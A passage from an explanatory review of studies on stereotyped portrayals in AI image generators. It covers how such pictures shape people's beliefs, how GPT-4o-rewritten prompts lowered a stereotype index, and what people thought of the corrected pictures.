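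The experiments on occupations changed who appeared, while the two on Middle Eastern people changed only how members of that group looked, which is one aspect of portrayal. People responded to both kinds of change, but no experiment combined them. The different questions also make it hard to compare the size of the effects.

Other recent experiments don't fill the gap. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* compared people who saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of them white men, with people who saw abstract patterns. Because the control pictures contained no people, the comparison can't separate the effect of who appeared from that of how they were portrayed. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) comes closer to isolating portrayal. Participants chose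 traits to describe men's and women's faces, while a simulated AI system recommended traits that reinforced, neutralised or challenged gender stereotypes. As the title indicates, the experiments both amplified and reversed stereotypical bias.

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) showed 291 Americans evidence of bias in Stable Diffusion XL, either as a table or as composite portraits that blended many generated faces. Both formats lowered participants' trust in AI and their belief that it treats groups equally. The researchers measured opinions of AI, not of the groups portrayed. They warn that the portraits could reinforce stereotypes if shown without an explanation.

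A direct test would need four sets of engineering pictures. Women would make up 10 percent of the engineers in two sets and 50 percent in the other two. In each pair, one set would show the women doing the technical work and the other would show them standing by and smiling. Participants would estimate how many engineers are women and choose someone to repair a machine. If showing more women standing by raised the estimate but made participants less likely to choose a woman, more representation would have improved one belief and worsened another.

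### How people judge corrected pictures

Users may not prefer the pictures that developers consider less harmful. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) generated 1,200 pictures from 100 prompts with DALL·E 3, Midjourney and a Stability AI model. The prompts were about nationalities, occupations and adjectives such as "beautiful". GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about whether each set of pictures reinforced a stereotype, for example through clothing, background or gender. The paper's Social Stereotype Index is the share of yes answers.

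The researchers next had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to avoid stereotypes and generated new pictures.

| Prompts | Index before | Index after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| Occupations | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Adjectives | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

The index gives every question equal weight, so a new background counts as much as a change in who appears. After rewriting, "a dietitian" still produced only women, but in more public settings. "A musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a concert instead of in a studio. The setting changed but the main person often didn't, which is the reverse of the biographies in which women became the majority.

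GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and scored the results. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements of the new occupational pictures 89 percent of the time. That doesn't on its own show that GPT-4o judged them well, because a program that always answered no would also score 89 percent if only 11 percent of the correct answers were yes.

Removing stereotypes could also make pictures less relevant. Pictures of "a Bangladeshi person" showed city streets and offices instead of markets and villages, which broadened the portrayal but sometimes left little that was specific to Bangladesh. For "a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new pictures no longer seemed connected to the prompt. Barve and colleagues add that some familiar details, such as a sushi chef's traditional clothes, are harmless.

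They then interviewed 17 people in the United States, who compared old and new pictures for nine prompts each without knowing that AI had made them. Participants preferred the new pictures in 72 of 153 comparisons and the old ones in 66, with no clear preference in 15. Many said they valued diversity but still found the stereotyped pictures closer to what they had imagined. One participant said the old pictures of "a beautiful person" matched expectations, but preferred the new, more varied set after seeing it.

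These preferences don't show which pictures are less harmful. A stereotype can look right because people have seen it often. One participant who was unsure what Bangladeshi people look like imagined Indian friends instead. Liu and colleagues found a clearer preference for corrected pictures when they asked people with years of experience of a country which pictures were least stereotypical or offensive.
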